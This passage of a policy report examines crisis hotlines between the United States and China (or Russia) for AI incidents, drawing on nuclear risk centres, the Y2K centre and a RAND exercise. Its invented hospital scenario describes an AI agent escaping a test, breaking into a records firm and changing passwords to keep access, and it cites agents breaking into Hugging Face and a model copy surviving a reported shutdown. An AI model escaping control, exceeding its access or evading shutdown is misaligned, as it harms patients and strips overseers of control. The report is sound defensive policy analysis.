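The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres handled more routine communication. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set them up and opened them the following year, one in the State Department and one at the Soviet defence ministry. Staff were on duty day and night, sending standard notifications about missile launches, inspections and weapons movements. Under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by February 2023.

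Most of these messages were useful because they were routine. Officers on both sides knew the forms, and a message alone did not suggest an emergency. An AI channel could likewise carry regular summaries of minor incidents, so that states would already be used to exchanging messages when a serious warning came.

Routine use did not protect the centres from politics. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and soon stopped the treaty's notifications, but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Moscow kept the warnings that protected it from a dangerous American mistake while dropping others in a wider dispute.

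In 2013 the two governments also agreed to use the centres for questions about cyber intrusions that caused national concern. On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration used this channel to warn Moscow about interference in the American election, and received a noncommittal reply. The channel worked and had trained staff at each end, but the United States believed Russia was interfering on purpose.

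China and the United States tried something similar in September 2015, when they agreed to respond to each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests. Ministers from the two countries last held the related talks in October 2017. Although neither government abolished the arrangement, it lost most of its value because the officials who knew one another moved to other jobs.

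### The year-2000 centre

Many older computers recorded years with two digits, and engineers feared that some would fail when 1999 became 2000. A failure in a missile-warning system could have produced a false alarm, so the United States and Russia set up a joint centre at an air force base in Colorado. About 20 Russian officers worked beside Americans there from late December 1999 until mid-January, watching data from American warning systems and keeping direct lines open to Moscow.

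At the centre, Russian officers could see the American data as it arrived, whereas with a hotline they would have had to trust a message about it. During the changeover, American sensors detected three short-range missiles that Russia had fired in its war in Chechnya, and this caused no alarm. But the warning systems did not suffer the feared computer failures, so nobody knows whether the officers in Colorado could have calmed leaders during a real scare.

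The arrangement depended on favourable conditions. Both sides knew the date of the danger, neither could gain from a false alarm, and the work would last only a few weeks. Even so, Russia broke off the preparations for months in 1999 to protest against NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. In June 2000 the two presidents agreed to create a permanent centre in Moscow. It never opened, partly because officials could not settle who would pay taxes and who would be liable for accidents.

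Governments do not know when the next AI incident will happen, but they could briefly place liaison officers in each other's emergency teams around some of the riskiest company tests, whose dates they know. The officers would see network activity but not the model itself, so this would reveal less than an inspection.

### Why lines stay silent

These cases suggest several reasons for silence. The sender may hope that nobody will find out, as with the false alarm of 1983. Officials may lack permission to speak, or their leaders may refuse contact to express anger, and either could explain why American calls went unanswered in 2001 and 2023. A message can also fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody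 had told the crews.

A plan helps most when messages get lost or officials lack permission to reply. Governments can test the route from the contact point to the person who needs the information, and they can authorise duty officers to acknowledge messages without seeking approval. They can also reduce secrecy by requiring companies to report incidents. But a plan cannot make a leader reply if that leader has decided that silence is useful.

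### A hospital outage, hour by hour

This invented example builds on the accidental hospital attack that Chan mentioned to VOA. An American company is testing an agent in California. The agent escapes and breaks into a Chinese firm that runs patient records for 20 hospitals. To keep its access, it changes the administrators' passwords, which locks the hospitals out.

Without a plan, events might go like this:

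- **Hour 0:** Doctors lose access to patient records and test results. Ambulances start taking patients elsewhere.
- **Hour 1:** The hospitals report the outage to the Chinese authorities.
- **Hour 5:** Investigators trace the commands to rented servers in the United States. They find stolen passwords and a little-known software flaw, both of which a spy might use.
- **Hour 9:** A patient dies, and relatives blame the outage on social media.
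- **Hour 10:** Chinese diplomats demand an explanation. American officials ask their own agencies, learn that none was involved, and say so.
- **Hour 16:** Beijing publicly accuses Washington, blocks traffic from American cloud companies and puts its cyber forces on alert. American commanders see the alert and respond with their own.
- **Hour 40:** An engineer in California notices that the agent used passwords it should not have had. The company's lawyers ask for time to check.
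- **Hour 90:** The company tells the US government, which tells Beijing. Chinese leaders have now been blaming the United States for three days.

Every official in this version behaves understandably, and the American denial is true but proves nothing.

Now suppose the two governments have a plan that lets the victim send the first message:

- **Hour 5:** Investigators trace the commands to the United States, as before. The damage to patient care meets the trigger.
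- **Hour 6:** A Chinese duty officer sends the server addresses, the times and a request to stop the traffic. The American duty officer acknowledges the message at once.
- **Hour 8:** The cloud company identifies its customer. The developer stops the agent and preserves the logs.
- **Hour 10:** Washington sends its notification. It gives an escaped test as the assumed cause and lists the passwords the agent changed and the accounts it created.
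- **Hour 12:** The hospitals use the list to regain access.
- **Hour 16:** Both governments confirm the outage and say they are exchanging information. China blocks traffic from the affected servers, which the plan describes as a defensive measure.
- **Hour 48:** Technical staff from the two countries begin comparing records.

The patient still dies, because the plan does nothing to prevent the intrusion and little to speed up the first five hours. But the explanation comes at hour 10 instead of hour 90, because the Chinese investigators can ask for help and the cloud company can find the customer. This part of the plan would not have helped in the Medicare case, because the victim didn't notice anything.

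### Where the plan still fails

Finding the agent's operator could take much longer than two hours. The agents that broke into Hugging Face sent data through other companies' services, so a cloud company might identify a customer that was itself a victim. If the search then led to a developer that didn't want to admit an escape, Washington could have nothing useful to report for days. The plan should require Washington to send a message at hour 10, even if only to say that the search is continuing. Otherwise Beijing can't tell whether Washington lacks information or is refusing to answer.

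A political order could stop the process at hour 6. During a trade dispute, the White House might tell the duty officer to say nothing until lawyers had considered whether a reply would admit liability. If the outage were in America and the agent Chinese, leaders in Beijing might give the same order. To reduce this risk, both governments could agree that an acknowledgement never implies blame, and let their computer emergency teams exchange passwords and server addresses without political approval. A leader could still block that exchange, but would have to forbid technical staff from helping hospitals.

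Distrust could make the notification useless at hour 10. Suppose Chinese officials put the chance of a deliberate attack at 43 per cent, as in the earlier example about logs. If Washington would issue a bare denial 95 per cent of the time after an accident and 90 per cent after an attack, the denial lowers their estimate only to about 42 per cent. A working list of the agent's hidden accounts would be stronger evidence of an accident, because an attacker would usually want to keep those accounts. If Washington would send such a list 80 per cent of the time after an accident and 20 per cent after an attack, the estimate falls to 16 per cent.

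That is still above the 10 per cent at which the government in the earlier example would take defensive measures. So the plan should allow Beijing some defensive measures, and state in advance which ones each side will treat as ordinary defence, such as blocking particular servers, and which it would consider threatening.

The message could also turn out to be wrong. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI system from eliminating the threat, and warns that lifting restrictions after containment alone could let the problem start again. OpenAI received a report that every model in the prototype's family had been shut down, then found another version running. If Washington announced that the danger was over and a second copy locked another hospital at hour 30, Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt the next message. The sender should say what it has stopped and what it has not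 yet checked.

A warning works only if every step succeeds. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the company identifies its agent in time, an 80 per cent chance that its government sends the message, an 80 per cent chance that the message reaches the other country's leaders promptly and a 70 per cent chance that they believe it enough to wait. All four steps would succeed only 31 per cent of the time. Adding a second route between emergency teams, with the same chances at the last three steps and independent of the first route, would raise this to 49 per cent. The second route would not help if the company never identified the agent, and the gain would shrink if one political order could close both routes.

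### What exercises have tested

Simulations can show which of these steps officials would find hardest. Smith and colleagues describe RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, in which players' responses depended on whom they blamed. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time. Current or former American government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. The last group consisted entirely of such officials, while the third had only one.

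Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The second half was set a week later, when players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

Players wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if it was behind the attack, but wanted its help to secure networks quickly if an AI agent had escaped control. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would help no matter who or what was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

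All four groups wanted to set up a back channel to Beijing before a crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI agent. They also doubted that the US government could shut down particular systems quickly, since it would need help from the companies that built and ran them, some of them abroad. Players in one group pointed out that such an agent might have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to coordinate. A warning line that ran over the ordinary internet could therefore fail in the most serious cases. A government might also hesitate to trust a message that the agent could have forged.

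The exercise is good evidence of what American officials and analysts think they lack, but weak evidence that a back channel would work, because nobody played the Chinese government and no group had a channel to use. The facilitators also told players the true cause in the second half, which removed the uncertainty that a real plan would have to overcome. RAND intended to run the scenario again with players who could attribute the attack quickly or had ready-made response plans to criticise.

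In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao proposes that the United States and China hold "joint or parallel" exercises on system failures and misinterpretation. Parallel exercises would be easier to arrange. Each government could run the hospital scenario at home with its own officials, then exchange a few results, such as how long a warning took to reach a minister and who had the authority to reply. Neither would have to reveal how it planned to retaliate. If both found that their duty officers could not acknowledge a message without a minister's approval, they could change that rule before anyone needed the warning line.
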